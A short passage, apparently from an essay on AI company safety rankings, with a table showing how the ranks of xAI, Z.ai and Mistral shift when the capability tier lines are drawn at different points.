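Finally, a publisher could show what the order would be if the tier lines were drawn elsewhere. None of the AI rankings discussed here does this, but it's easy to work out. The table combines the grades from the 2026 AI Safety Index with three capability lines applied to Epoch AI's September data.

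| Line | xAI | Z.ai | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiers | 7th of 9 | 5th of 9 | 9th of 9 |
| 10 points below the leader | 6th of 7, upper | 1st of 2, lower | 2nd of 2, lower |
| 15 points below | 7th of 8, upper | 5th of 8, upper | 1st of 1, lower |
| 20 points below | 7th of 9, upper | 5th of 9, upper | 9th of 9, upper |

xAI is near the bottom of its group whichever line the compilers choose, so its low rank doesn't depend on that choice. Mistral comes first under one line, but only because no other company is in its tier. A company could still advertise whichever result suits it best, but anyone could look up the others, and it would gain less by trimming its figures to get under one particular line.
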